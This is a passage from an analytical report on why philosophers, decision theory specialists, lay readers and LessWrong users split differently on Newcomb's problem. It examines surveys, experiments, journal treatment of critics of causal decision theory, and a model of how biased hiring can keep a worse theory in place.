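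If nobody ever changed their mind, the whole shift would have to come from who stays in philosophy. Two-boxing undergraduates would have to be about 1.7 times as likely as one-boxing ones to join the faculty, and four times as likely to become decision theorists, to account for the views of specialists in 2020. If people's views had no effect on whether they stayed, about a quarter of the one-boxing undergraduates who joined the faculty would have to switch to two-boxing, as would nearly 60% of those who became specialists, with nobody switching the other way.

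The difference between undergraduates and faculty is modest, and would easily be explained if a few students left philosophy and a few others were persuaded to switch sides. The true difference may be even smaller, because only 75 undergraduates picked a side, and at the low end of the margin of error they hardly differ from the faculty.

Two-boxing rises more at the step to specialist, though self-selection could plausibly explain a good part of that rise. Very few students go on to decision theory, and those who do have to enjoy it. Someone who finds two-boxing obvious will probably get more out of a literature where much of the work refines CDT than someone who thinks the theory fails on its most famous example. A one-boxer might leave for another field without anyone discouraging her. But the figures are just as compatible with training or with persuasion by good arguments.

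A more specific version of the self-selection story is that decision theory attracts people whose outlook favours two-boxing. Shulman found some support for this in the 2009 data. Two-boxers were more likely to be atheists and to be physicalists about consciousness, meaning they think it is wholly physical. Most theists with an opinion chose one box. Specialists in decision theory were also more atheistic and more physicalist than faculty in general.

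Atheism is associated with two-boxing, but too weakly to explain much of the gap between specialists and the faculty average. The correlation was 0.125 across 655 pairs of answers. If we treat both questions as yes-or-no choices, that corresponds to atheists being about 16 points more likely than theists to take both boxes. But 83% of the faculty who picked a side on God were already atheists, so even if every specialist were an atheist, two-boxing among specialists would exceed the faculty average by less than three points. The actual gap was 11 points in 2009 and 22 in 2020. Physicalism overlaps heavily with atheism, so including it probably wouldn't explain much more of the gap.

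### Readers and viewers

In most polls of the general public, one-boxers outnumber two-boxers, but the margin varies widely. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that 483 of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who sent in their answers, or 74%, were one-boxers, close to the share in the first letters. In 2016 the *Guardian* polled more than 31,000 people and 53.5% chose one box, according to Yost and Mebius in *The Obvious Problem That No One Can Agree On*, a video for the YouTube channel Veritasium. The channel also polled its own audience, and two-thirds of more than 24,000 responses were for one box.

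Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls on Newcomb's problem they could find and saw the same overall pattern. Professional philosophers, especially specialists, favoured two boxes by a substantial margin, while most other groups leaned towards one box.

The size of these polls is little reason to trust them. With 31,000 votes, chance would move the *Guardian* figure by only about half a point, yet the polls differ from each other by up to 20 points. The results depend on who chose to answer and what they had just read. The readers of *Scientific American* had seen an argument for each side before they wrote in. Veritasium's viewers presumably hadn't seen the video's arguments when they answered, since the video reports their answers.

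About 70% or more of a popular science magazine's readers favoured one box in the 1970s, as did about 67% of a popular science channel's viewers roughly half a century later. Over the same period, CDT was developed and became the standard view among specialists. If the lay figures are even roughly right, they suggest that whatever produced the specialists' majority operated within philosophy and had little effect on the science-minded public. That fits training, professional self-selection and good technical arguments equally well, but counts against any explanation based on a change in the wider culture.

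Unlike polls, the letters also show why people reached their answers. Nozick reported in Gardner's column that many one-boxers had calculated the expected winnings and seen no puzzle. Many others thought that dominance reasoning was an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this misunderstands two-boxers, who fully expect to leave with $1,000 and think they should take both boxes anyway. The two-boxers who wrote in made almost no effort to explain where the one-boxers had gone wrong.

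Some writers had different problems in mind. Several said their choice would depend on when the predictor made its forecast. They would try to settle on one box if it was still watching while they were deciding, and take both if it had finished before they heard of the problem. Several others thought such a predictor might force us to accept that causes can come after their effects. Someone who believes that isn't disagreeing with CDT, because one-boxing is the right choice under CDT if your choice could cause the earlier forecast.

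### Experiments on people without training

Psychologists have tried to remove this ambiguity. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larsson put the problem to 19 people, and 17 took one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* points out that these participants may have thought their choice could influence the prediction.

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky addressed that worry in 1992. Their predictor was a fictitious computer program that forecast people's choices from an existing database, which leaves little room for backward causation. Of 40 participants, 65% still chose one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though they could influence something that they don't believe they can influence. The experiment shows what people chose, but this explanation of their choices favors one side of the dispute. It assumes that one-boxing makes no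 sense without backward causation, which evidential decision theorists deny. With such a small sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two larger experiments with very different results. In both, a game-show host offers you $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether you will accept, and it has made two million predictions without a known error. If it predicted that you would refuse, $1 million has gone into your bank account. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing.

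| | Mechanical Turk experiment | Prolific experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 343 | 320 |
| Left after checks on attention and understanding | 99 | 92 |
| How the machine predicts | Not explained | It collects information about you before the show |
| Questions about the payoffs | Two, covering only correct predictions | Four, intended to cover wrong predictions as well |
| Chose one box | 84 (85%) | 31 (34%) |
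| Chose two boxes | 15 (15%) | 61 (66%) |

Mechanical Turk and Prolific are websites that pay people small sums to complete online tasks. All participants lived in the United States, and none saw an argument for either side.

The gap between the two results is 51 points, more than twice the gap between specialists and philosophers in general in 2020. The two versions differed by a sentence about how the machine works, two additional questions and the website used. Because these all changed at once, and nobody assigned participants to the versions at random, it is hard to know which differences mattered.

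The experimenters suspect that the questions made the difference, since the added sentence resembles what Shafir and Tversky told their participants, most of whom took one box anyway. Someone who has to work out what happens when the machine is wrong has to notice that nothing she does now can change whether the million is in the account. The experimenters suggest that people normally follow a rule of thumb that two things that always go together must be causally connected, and that they stop following it when they think about the mismatched cases. On their account, untrained people take one box mostly because of a tacit mistake about causation, and the more clearly an experiment rules that mistake out, the more people will take both boxes.

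That may be right, but there are two other ways to read the result. The questions also filtered the sample, since anyone who got one wrong was left out of the analysis. People who find it hard to imagine the machine failing may have been more likely to get the questions about failure wrong, and also more likely to one-box. Excluding them would raise the share of two-boxers without changing anybody's mind. Both experiments excluded 71% of their recruits, so even a modest bias in who passed could affect the result considerably.

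A one-boxer will also object that the extra questions are not neutral, because they direct attention to outcomes that almost never happen, given the machine's record. A two-boxer can equally object that the Mechanical Turk version, which had questions only about correct predictions, directs attention away from those outcomes. Both sides accept all four payoffs but disagree about how much weight the unlikely ones deserve, so it isn't obvious which version gives people the better understanding of their situation.

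Philosophy teachers usually introduce Newcomb's problem with a table of all four outcomes, as do most textbooks. If merely working through those outcomes moves people towards two-boxing, a seminar could have the same effect even if the teacher never gave an opinion. Two-thirds of the untrained people in the Prolific experiment took both boxes, compared with 70% to 78% of specialists who picked a side. So part of the profession's apparent influence might come from how people first meet the problem. We could call this education if the table makes the problem clearer, or framing if it biases people towards one answer.

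The experimenters also asked people to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would rather discover they had made. As Horwich pointed out, a consistent two-boxer should hope to learn that she refused the thousand. Joyce explains why Newcomb's problem feels so difficult by distinguishing what to do from what to hope for. Most untrained two-boxers in the Prolific experiment didn't draw this distinction, since 56 of the 61 preferred to learn that they had taken the thousand.

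Untrained two-boxers therefore don't seem to hold causal decision theory implicitly. Some may just have wanted their two answers to match, but the finding weakens any claim that people two-box because they grasp the difference between getting evidence of a good outcome and causing one. If specialists do grasp it, they probably learned it along with the theory. The experiments also found no link between two-boxing and caring less about the past in general, for instance by preferring that a painful episode be in the past.

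### One answer, several beliefs

Even someone who understands the problem perfectly may say "one box" without believing that a one-boxing theory is correct. Shulman pointed out in an earlier post, *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem*, that a person who isn't sure which decision theory is right might take one box as a hedge, because far more money is at stake if one-boxing is right than if two-boxing is.

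The arithmetic is easy if the predictor is perfect. According to EDT, one-boxing is better by $999,000. According to CDT, it is worse by $1,000. Suppose you give probability q to EDT and the rest to CDT, and weigh the two amounts against each other. One-boxing wins whenever

q × $999,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

which is true whenever q is above 0.1%. You could be 99% sure that CDT is right and still take one box. If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, each theory would see $1,000 at stake, and you would take one box only if you thought EDT more likely than not. Shulman's example is someone who gives one-boxing theories a one-in-ten chance, and who might therefore one-box at the usual stakes but not at two to one.

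It is debatable whether we can compare stakes across theories this way. But people may hedge like this without having heard of the idea, and the surveys recorded only whether they would take one box or two. Some one-boxers in every poll may therefore think that CDT is probably correct. It is much less likely that two-boxers lean towards EDT, since hardly anyone who did would take both boxes as a hedge. So the polls probably understate support for CDT, by an unknown amount. Asking the same people about a version with $2,000 in the opaque box would help to estimate that amount.

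### Shulman's question about LessWrong

In the 2012 LessWrong survey, 726 people chose one box and 78 chose two. Another 53 weren't sure, 86 didn't understand the question, and 240 gave no answer. Shulman asked the site's readers why they differed so much from philosophers, and he took the majority view among experts as a reason to re-examine his own one-boxing.

His correlations make the puzzle harder. Atheism and physicalism were popular on LessWrong, and among philosophers both correlate with two-boxing. If that general outlook determined people's answers, LessWrong readers should have leaned towards two-boxing, but they favoured one-boxing. Something more particular to the site, or to the kind of people who read it, must have outweighed the tendency of atheists and physicalists to two-box.

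Replies to his post offered several explanations. One reader credited the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, who had argued forcefully for one-boxing, and added that most philosophers hadn't met the problem through him. Another had found one-boxing obvious before reading Yudkowsky on the subject, and thought that the people who stayed on the site were a self-selected group to whom its whole way of thinking made sense. A third suspected groupthink, having often seen forums with nearly identical purposes settle on quite different views. This reader also wondered whether LessWrong readers took the question to be "what should I do to win?" while others took it to be about abstract logic. Hedging against uncertainty probably explains little, since most respondents to a follow-up poll were at least 99% confident in one-boxing.

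The reader who suspected groupthink also suggested a good way to test for it, by giving the problem to people who resembled LessWrong's readers but had never read about it there. Veritasium's audience roughly fits that description, since it is large, interested in science and presumably mostly not on LessWrong. About 67% of them took one box, compared with 44% of philosophers in 2020 and 90% of LessWrong readers. So roughly half of the gap between philosophers and LessWrong readers may reflect a difference between philosophers and science enthusiasts in general. If so, only the other half needs an explanation specific to LessWrong, and conformity is one of several possibilities. The estimate is crude, because the polls used different wordings and Veritasium's viewers surely differ from LessWrong's readers in other ways.

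A lopsided majority isn't in itself a sign of conformity. The participants in the Mechanical Turk experiment belonged to no community with a view on the subject and had no reputation to protect, yet they took one box almost as often as LessWrong readers. Specialists favor two-boxing by a smaller majority than LessWrong readers favor one-boxing. This could mean that specialists feel less pressure to agree, but it could equally mean that the arguments for two-boxing are less decisive than LessWrong readers take the arguments for one-boxing to be.

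To detect conformity in either group, researchers would need to vary only what people know about their peers. For example, they could tell a random half of respondents how specialists divide before asking for an answer. None of the surveys did this. It is still reasonable to suspect conformity in both communities, but there is no direct evidence of it in either.

### How much of the variation lies between groups

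It would be useful to have a single number for how much group membership matters. The calculation that follows is this report's own. Take two groups, count them equally, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of one-boxers among those who picked a side, with m as their average. The variance of people's answers, a standard measure of how much they differ, is m(1 − m). The part of it that lies between the groups is the square of half the difference between p₁ and p₂. So the share of variance between the groups is

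((p₁ − p₂) / 2)² ÷ (m(1 − m))

In 2020, 22% of specialists and 44% of all philosophers were one-boxers. If the two groups are weighted equally, group membership explains about 5.5% of the variance in choices. This figure is the square of half the difference between the shares (0.111² = 0.0123) divided by m(1 − m) = 0.222, where m is the average of the two shares. The same calculation gives much larger figures for other pairs of groups.

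| Groups compared | One-boxers in each | Share of variance between them |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists and all philosophers | 22% and 44% | about 5% |
| Specialists and LessWrong readers | 22% and 90% | about 47% |
| Mechanical Turk and Prolific participants | 85% and 34% | about 27% |

Knowing whether someone is a specialist or a philosopher drawn from the whole profession therefore helps little in predicting whether she will take one box or both, while knowing whether she is a specialist or a LessWrong reader helps a great deal. It does not follow that social causes account for around 5% of the disagreement inside philosophy, or for nearly half of the disagreement between specialists and LessWrong.

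Social causes could matter much more than the figure suggests, because they can act within groups without creating a difference between them. If every philosopher copied her first teacher's view, and specialists and other philosophers had the same mix of teachers, all of the disagreement would be social in origin, but the share of variance between the groups would be zero. The figure also excludes any pressure that affects both groups equally. If one textbook had persuaded the whole profession to move 20 points towards two-boxing, the gap between specialists and other philosophers would be the same as if the textbook had had no influence.

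Social causes could also be much less important than the figure suggests, since groups can differ for other reasons. Specialists might have understood the arguments better, or LessWrong's readers might have noticed something that specialists missed. People might also have joined one group or the other because of views they already held. In the experiments on untrained people, 27% of the variance lies between the Mechanical Turk and Prolific participants, even though no hiring committee, teacher or online community separated them.

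The percentages also depend on counting the groups equally, which is only a convenience, since specialists are a small part of the profession. If we instead divide the philosophers who picked a side in 2020 into 45 specialists and about 700 others, only about 1.3% of the variance lies between the two groups.

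## Whether philosophy journals reward or exclude critics of the standard view

Philosophers build their careers largely by publishing in journals. Editors choose papers with advice from referees, who are other specialists in the subject. Since most specialists take both boxes, a paper attacking causal decision theory (CDT) will often go to a referee who thinks the theory is roughly right, which could either help or hurt critics.

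Referees trained in CDT may filter out its critics without meaning to. A referee should recommend rejecting a paper that rests on a mistake, and someone who accepts CDT will suspect a mistake sooner in an attack on it than in a defence. Critics would then publish less, and fewer would get jobs that let them keep writing on the subject.

But editors also want papers that say something new, and a new counterexample to the leading theory does that almost by definition. If journals reward such papers, attacking CDT helps a philosopher's career. It may also keep CDT at the centre of the subject, because critics have to explain the theory before presenting a counterexample, and defenders have to refine it in reply.

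Leading journals should contain few criticisms of CDT if referees filter out critics, and many if journals reward them. CDT could remain the standard view in either case, so we can't infer from its status whether journals exclude or reward critics.

### A topic model of twelve journals

Brian Weatherson's *A History of Philosophy Journals, Volume 1* (2022) is the most systematic record of what leading journals published. It covers research articles in English from twelve journals between 1876 and 2013. Weatherson explains in the *Introduction* that when he began, 2013 was the last year for which the digital library JSTOR had every issue of all twelve.

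Weatherson classified 32,261 articles with a statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation, which starts from a count of how often each word occurs in each article. It treats a topic as a set of probabilities for words and an article as a mixture of topics, then searches for the topics that best account for the counts. He set the number of topics at 90 after some experimenting, and named them himself. He explains in *The Ninety Topics* that each article gets a probability for every topic, and that he assigned each article to its most probable topic. A 1999 article called "The Cartesian Circle" scored 0.6 for early modern philosophy, a high probability for one topic out of 90.

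The main model has a topic called *Decision Theory* with 235 articles, or 0.7% of the total. Most are technical papers about how to value outcomes, which is partly why Weatherson filed the topic under ethics in *Classifying the One Hundred Topics and SubTopics*. A separate model, limited to epistemology articles from 1945 on, produced a topic with the same name but only 22 articles, whose keywords include "box", "choose" and "causally". The literature on Newcomb's problem is probably larger than that, because some of it likely sits in the main model's topic, whose keywords also include "box". Twenty-two articles is also a normal size for a topic in the epistemology model, where *Disagreement*, a well-known debate about how to respond when equally well-informed people disagree with you, has 21.

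Weatherson lists ten characteristic articles for the smaller topic, all published between 2000 and 2012. Three are by Arif Ahmed, one by Huw Price and one by Andy Egan, all of whom have criticised CDT. Egan's and Price's articles both appeared in *Philosophical Review*, one of the most selective journals in philosophy, which would not have happened if it strictly excluded critics. Ahmed and Price, who wrote four of the ten articles, defend evidential reasoning, although only about a fifth of specialists would take one box. So critics were, if anything, more prominent on this list than in the profession.

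Ten articles are a small sample, though, and at least three of the other five are not about rational choice. The method also can't distinguish an attack from a defence, because both use the same words. Weatherson's twelve journals don't include *Synthese* or *Erkenntnis*, which published two of the main replies to Egan, so a search of the twelve would find Egan's attack but not those replies.

### Egan's psychopath button

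In a 2005 draft of *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan counted himself among the many philosophers who had converted to CDT because of the failings of evidential decision theory (EDT). The 2007 published version contains his best-known case, which Schwarz summarises as follows. You can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. You would like them dead unless you are one yourself. You are confident that you aren't one, but also that only a psychopath would press the button.

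Joyce (2012) assigns payoffs to a companion case about shooting someone, and they suit the button just as well. Pressing is worth −30 if you are a psychopath and 10 if you aren't, and not pressing is worth 0. If p is your credence that you are a psychopath, CDT values pressing at

U(press) = 10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p = 10 − 40p

Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that you are a psychopath if you press, and a 1% chance if you don't. Then p depends on how likely you think you are to press.

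| Your credence that you will press | Your credence that you are a psychopath | CDT's value for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 9.6 |
| 27% | 25% | 0 |
| 100% | 90% | −26 |

Someone who starts out sure she won't press puts p at 1%, so under CDT she should press. Once she has decided to press, she should think she is very probably a psychopath, in which case pressing will kill her. If she then decides against it, p falls back to 1% and pressing looks good again. Neither decision is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense, because neither still looks best once she has made it. Under EDT, she uses the 90% from the start, so pressing has a value of −26 and she should leave the button alone, which is what most people think she should do.

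This case is more awkward for causal theorists than Newcomb's problem, where they can say that taking one box is good news about money that your choice can't affect. With the button, the bad news is about what pressing it would cause, which is what you should consider according to CDT.

### Repairs to the theory

Frank Arntzenius proposed in 2008 that deliberation can end in a mixed decision, in which you settle on a probability of pressing instead of on one act. With these numbers, the probability is about 27%. At that point, pressing and not pressing have the same expected utility, so you have no reason to move in either direction. But as usually calculated, a mixture is never worth more than the better of its two acts, so expected utility gives you no reason to prefer the mixture to either act.

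Joyce kept the formula but held that you may act on it only after taking account of all the free evidence about what your act would cause, including your own inclinations. The initial value of 9.6 leaves some of this evidence out. As you start to favour pressing, you should become more worried that you are a psychopath, and you should keep revising until your beliefs settle, which happens at the 27% line in the table. Both acts are then equally good, so CDT no longer requires you to press the button but still permits it, which will disappoint anyone who thinks that pressing is plainly irrational.

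Another reply, *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, objects that Egan judges CDT's advice using a different description of the situation from the one CDT evaluated. With the numbers above, CDT recommends pressing given your beliefs before deciding, but that advice looks terrible given your beliefs afterwards. The reply concludes that the case isn't a counterexample, but admits that CDT can recommend acts that look wrong as soon as you decide on them.

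Ahmed, CDT's most persistent critic, also rejected Egan's examples. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argued that Egan's cases don't refute CDT unless Newcomb's problem already does. In *Push the Button* (2012), he argued that someone with transitive preferences can't consistently approve of CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem while condemning it in cases like Egan's. The 2012 paper is among Weatherson's ten characteristic articles, so a count of papers by critics would include one whose immediate target was another critic's argument, and which a defender of CDT could cite in the theory's defence.

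### Ahmed's bets on the past and the laws

Ahmed's own cases involve determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Boris Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a version in which you are certain that determinism is true. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and either act places a bet on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws guarantee that you will keep it down.

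| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| You raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| You keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

You can't affect the past or the laws, so CDT uses the same credence in P for both acts. Call it c. The expected payoffs are

- Raise your arm: 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1
- Keep it down: c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

Raising your arm is $9 better for every value of c, so CDT recommends it. But if you raise your arm, P must be false and you lose $1, whereas if you keep it down, P must be true and you win $1. CDT therefore prefers a certain loss to a certain gain. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can at least say that she got $1,000 more than she otherwise would have. That thought is less comforting here, because you know in advance that the other bet wins.

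In a second case, you choose between asserting and denying a deterministic law L that you firmly believe, and you want only to say something true. CDT never ranks asserting L higher, at least on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which holds the past fixed. Suppose that asserting L would be speaking the truth. The past and L then guarantee that you assert it, so if you had denied L after the same past, L would have been false and your denial true. So whenever asserting L would be speaking the truth, denying it would be too, and CDT gives denying L at least as high a value.

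A causal theorist could reply that someone who is certain that the past fixes her act has no real choice. But this conflicts with the view of many philosophers that determinism is compatible with choosing. Other causal theorists would change the counterfactuals so that the laws stay fixed and the past varies slightly. Kment shows that this gives the right answer in both of Ahmed's cases but the wrong answer in a slightly different bet.

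Kment's own solution combines the two theories. On his view, you evaluate your options by EDT assuming that facts beyond your influence determine your act, and by CDT assuming that they don't, then average the results, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is. He therefore gives up the unrestricted dominance principle that persuaded many people to take both boxes. He still thinks Newcomb cases support CDT against EDT, and his theory gives the same answer as CDT in some versions of them.

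### The published debate after 2013

Kment observes that counterexamples to CDT have "proliferated", and its defenders have kept responding. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argued that the usual case for taking both boxes rests on a false dominance principle, then gave a different argument for taking both. Adam Elga, a causal theorist himself, posed a dilemma for CDT under determinism, and Melissa Fusco's reply works around an assumption of his proof. Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren modified CDT to handle the law cases, while Brad Armendt and Dmitri Gallow addressed cases like Egan's.

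The table below lists journal articles published since 2013 by critics whom Kment cites, along with Kment's own article and some prominent replies and repairs. It omits books and is not a complete count. It probably overrepresents critics, because Kment was writing about counterexamples.

| Year | Article | Journal | Position on CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Ahmed, *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* | *Philosophical Review* | Against |
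| 2014 | Ahmed, *Dicing with Death* | *Analysis* | Against |
| 2019 | Spencer and Wells, *Why Take Both Boxes?* | *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* | Against, but for two-boxing |
| 2019 | Armendt, *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* | *Journal of Philosophy* | For |
| 2020 | Gallow, *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* | *Journal of Philosophy* | Revises it |
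| 2021 | Spencer, *An Argument against Causal Decision Theory* | *Analysis* | Against |
| 2021 | Williamson and Sandgren, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* | *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* | Revises it |
| 2022 | Elga, *Confession of a Causal Decision Theorist* | *Analysis* | Against |
| 2023 | Kment | *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* | Combines it with EDT |
| 2024 | Fusco, *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* | *Noûs* | For |

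Leading journals also published critics of CDT with ties to AI research. *Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, and an argument by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021. So even if referees reject some papers for criticizing CDT, they accept a good many others that do.

This record fits the idea that journals reward counterexamples much better than the idea that they exclude critics. In its instructions to authors, the *Journal of Philosophy* asks for "sustained, original contributions" and says it won't consider manuscripts that mainly comment on articles published elsewhere. A new counterexample easily meets these conditions, but a defence of CDT against a counterexample in another journal may not, unless it offers a new theory.

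Egan, Spencer and Wells all criticised CDT without recommending one-boxing, so their attacks did little damage to two-boxing but more to the theory itself. In 1981 Lewis could argue that the rival formulations of CDT shared one idea, and they agreed about ordinary cases. The versions that philosophers defend now give different answers in the button case: on the original formula you should press, on Arntzenius's proposal you end up with a mixed decision, and on Joyce's either act is permissible. CDT is therefore less settled than it was before 2007, though the attacks and repairs have kept it at the centre of research. Surveys that ask how many boxes to take can't measure how much confidence specialists have lost in CDT, because a philosopher can give up Lewis's formula and still take both.

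### Acceptance rates and small biases

Leading journals reject nearly everything. PJIP (2024), a directory of philosophy journals, collected acceptance rates for 2023, and some journals publish their own.

| Journal | Period | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethics* | 2023 | 1.5% |
| *Journal of Philosophy* | March to May 2024 | 1.6% |
| *Philosophical Review* | 2023 | 2.2% |
| *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* | 2024 | 10% |
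| Average of 50 journals | 2023 | 21.1% |

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* received 607 submissions in 2024, by its own figures. PJIP's *Philosophy Journal Statistics Pages* (2024) warns that journals may calculate their statistics differently. Who reports the figures matters even more. The American Philosophical Association's page on the *Journal of Philosophy* gives an acceptance rate of 21.55%, based on results that authors volunteered to a survey site run for the association. That is 13 times the journal's own figure, presumably because authors are more eager to report acceptances than rejections.

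An acceptance rate can also mislead if it is calculated before the journal has decided on every paper. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) reported that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted only one of the 403 papers submitted in the first half of 2025. But the journal was still considering 108 of them and had sent back nine more for revision. In a comment, Weatherson estimated from the previous year's figures that about 90% of invited revisions succeed.

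The same statistics show that editors turned down 192 papers without sending them to referees, and another 63 with comments, so about three-quarters of the rejections came from editors alone. If journals filter out CDT's critics, much of the filtering may happen before a specialist in decision theory sees the paper. A non-specialist editor may have no view on CDT but think Newcomb's problem is too narrow a subject, which would hurt both sides equally.

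Most rejections can be explained without bias. The *Journal of Philosophy* publishes about thirty papers a year, and in January 2026 it stopped taking new submissions to clear a backlog of accepted papers. Refereeing may also be noisy. Daily Nous' *Rejection Rates Should Not Be a Measure of Journal Quality* describes a model in which editors who want a high rejection rate have a motive to tolerate mistakes in peer review, because unpredictable decisions encourage more authors to submit. The model has only one journal, so it may not describe philosophy well, but if refereeing is noisy, a single rejection is weak evidence of hostility to critics.

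Even so, a modest bias could matter when two referees must both approve a paper. Suppose that four-fifths of referees accept CDT, and that they are half as likely to approve an attack on it as an equally good paper on something else. Each referee's average chance of approving the attack falls to 60% of normal. If the referees judge independently, the chance that both approve falls to 36% of normal. Critics could still publish papers but would need nearly three times as many attempts for each one.

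A bias for or against critics of causal decision theory (CDT) would be almost impossible to detect in one journal's records. Suppose a journal accepts 2% of papers defending CDT and 1% of equally good papers attacking it. A study would need about 2,300 submissions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The *Journal of Philosophy* receives perhaps 950 papers a year. If 1% of them concern CDT, collecting enough would take over four centuries.

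### Prestige

The best evidence of unequal treatment in academic philosophy concerns prestige. Helen De Cruz, in *Prestige Bias* (2018), examined 1,254 permanent or tenure-track appointments made between 2012 and 2017. Of the 97 made by departments in the top 20 of a reputational ranking, 88 went to people with doctorates from top-20 departments and only one to someone from an unranked department. De Cruz grants that these figures alone can't separate the effect of prestige from that of ability. She also cites studies of management and sociology in which graduates of prestigious departments got better jobs than others with comparable publication records.

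This evidence is about hiring and may not apply to refereeing. The *Journal of Philosophy* requires authors to remove anything that would identify them, which should limit the influence of a famous name or university. But referees still see a paper's conclusion, so anonymity doesn't protect against a referee who dislikes attacks on CDT.

Prestige may still affect which critics get published. Ahmed and Price worked at Cambridge, and Kment and Elga at Princeton. Good departments give people time to write and colleagues who know what referees expect, so a critic there has a better chance than one who works outside universities. But defenders of CDT at such departments have the same advantages, so prestige does not explain why two-boxers outnumber one-boxers among academic philosophers.

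De Cruz also argues that leading general journals concentrate on a few fields, mainly language, epistemology, metaphysics and mind, and that job-seekers may change their subject to suit these journals. Records of rejected papers would not show this pressure.

### Papers nobody can count

We can't tell whether journals treat critics of CDT fairly without knowing how many papers each side submitted and how good they were. Suppose that journals receive 60 attacks on CDT and 20 defences of similar quality, and publish four of each. The defenders' acceptance rate would be three times the critics', even though both sides published the same number of papers. If the journals instead received 20 attacks and 60 defences, publishing four of each would favour the critics.

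Rejected papers often appear later in another journal, which hides the first decision, or are never published. Journals keep referees' reports confidential, so outsiders seldom learn why a paper was rejected. A rejected paper on functional decision theory is an exception, because one of its referees explained his objections publicly.

Unwritten papers are even harder to count. A graduate student who doubts CDT may choose another subject because her supervisor thinks the question is closed, which makes dissent look rarer than it is. But a student who accepts CDT may also write nothing about it, because "the standard theory is right" isn't much of a thesis for an article, and that makes dissent look more common than it is.

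Researchers could measure referees' bias directly by writing two versions of a paper, one attacking CDT and one defending it, matched as closely as possible in quality, and sending each referee one version at random. They would also need to ask the referees which theory they accept. Even if two-boxers marked down the attack by the same amount as one-boxers marked down the defence, critics would still be at a disadvantage because there are more two-boxers.

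## Models of how hiring and promotion can keep a theory in place

A bias too small to find in one journal's records could still matter if it builds up over generations. Philosophers who get permanent jobs help to choose the next generation, so a slight preference for like-minded candidates makes the larger camp grow and gives it more votes in the next round of hiring. In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, the economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) worked out when this process can keep a worse theory in place. They compare it to laboratory experiments on two species of flour beetle, which eat each other's eggs more readily than their own. One species always died out, but it wasn't always the one that did worse in isolation.

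### Two camps and a promotion test

The model has two theories, one of which describes the world better, though nobody knows which. Each scientist accepts one theory for life, and students adopt their supervisor's theory. When a student comes up for tenure (a permanent post), a randomly chosen tenured scientist decides whether to grant it. Candidates who fail leave the field.

Suppose first that evaluators test candidates only on the quality of their research. The better theory leads to better research on average, but luck and talent also matter, so the test makes mistakes. Let a be the chance that it rejects a candidate from the camp with the better theory, and let P, its power, be the chance that it rejects a candidate from the other camp. The gap P − a measures how well the test distinguishes the camps.

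Now add homophily, h. Evaluators from the better camp make both kinds of mistake less often, by a fraction h, and evaluators from the worse camp make them more often by the same fraction. If the better camp holds a share s of the tenured posts, homophily multiplies the overall rate of both mistakes by

m = 1 + h × (1 − 2s)

which is above 1 whenever the better camp is in the minority. A candidate from the better camp then gets tenure with probability 1 − m × a, and one from the worse camp with probability m × (1 − P). Call the difference between these D. If each tenured scientist trains candidates at a rate r, and both camps retire at the same rate, then

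rate of change of s = r × s × (1 − s) × D

Without homophily, D is just P − a. That is always positive, so the better theory eventually wins, and low power only delays it. With homophily, D can be negative when s is small. The better theory is sure to win from any starting point, however small, only if

P ≥ a + h / (1 + h)

If power is lower than this, the better theory wins only if its initial share is above

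s* = ½ × [1 − (P − a) / (h × (1 − (P − a)))]

and otherwise it dies out.

### A numerical example

Suppose the unbiased test turns down half of the better camp's candidates and homophily is 10%. The table compares a test with 52% power to one with 80% power. Each cell gives the chance of tenure for a candidate from the better camp, then for one from the worse camp.

| | Power 52% | Power 80% |
|---|---|---|
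| No homophily | 50% and 48% | 50% and 20% |
| Homophily, better camp holds 25% of posts | 47.5% and 50.4% | 47.5% and 21% |
| Homophily, better camp holds 60% of posts | 51% and 47% | 51% and 19.6% |
| Initial share the better camp needs | about 40% | any |

With a power of 52%, a camp that starts with a quarter of the posts sees its share shrink, even though its members do slightly better work than their rivals and are no more biased. Raising the power to just under 55% would make its share grow instead. The homophily is fairly mild, since an evaluator from the rival camp passes about 53% of her own side's candidates and 45% of the other side's.

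Michaillat writes in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences* that even the slightest bias may halt progress. That is true only if the test barely distinguishes better theories from worse ones. With homophily of 1%, the gap between P and a would have to be under one percentage point. Akerlof and Michaillat also report that a worse theory can win even when a committee decides, or when the better theory's supporters are more biased or train more students.

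### Copernicus, Crocker and the surgeons

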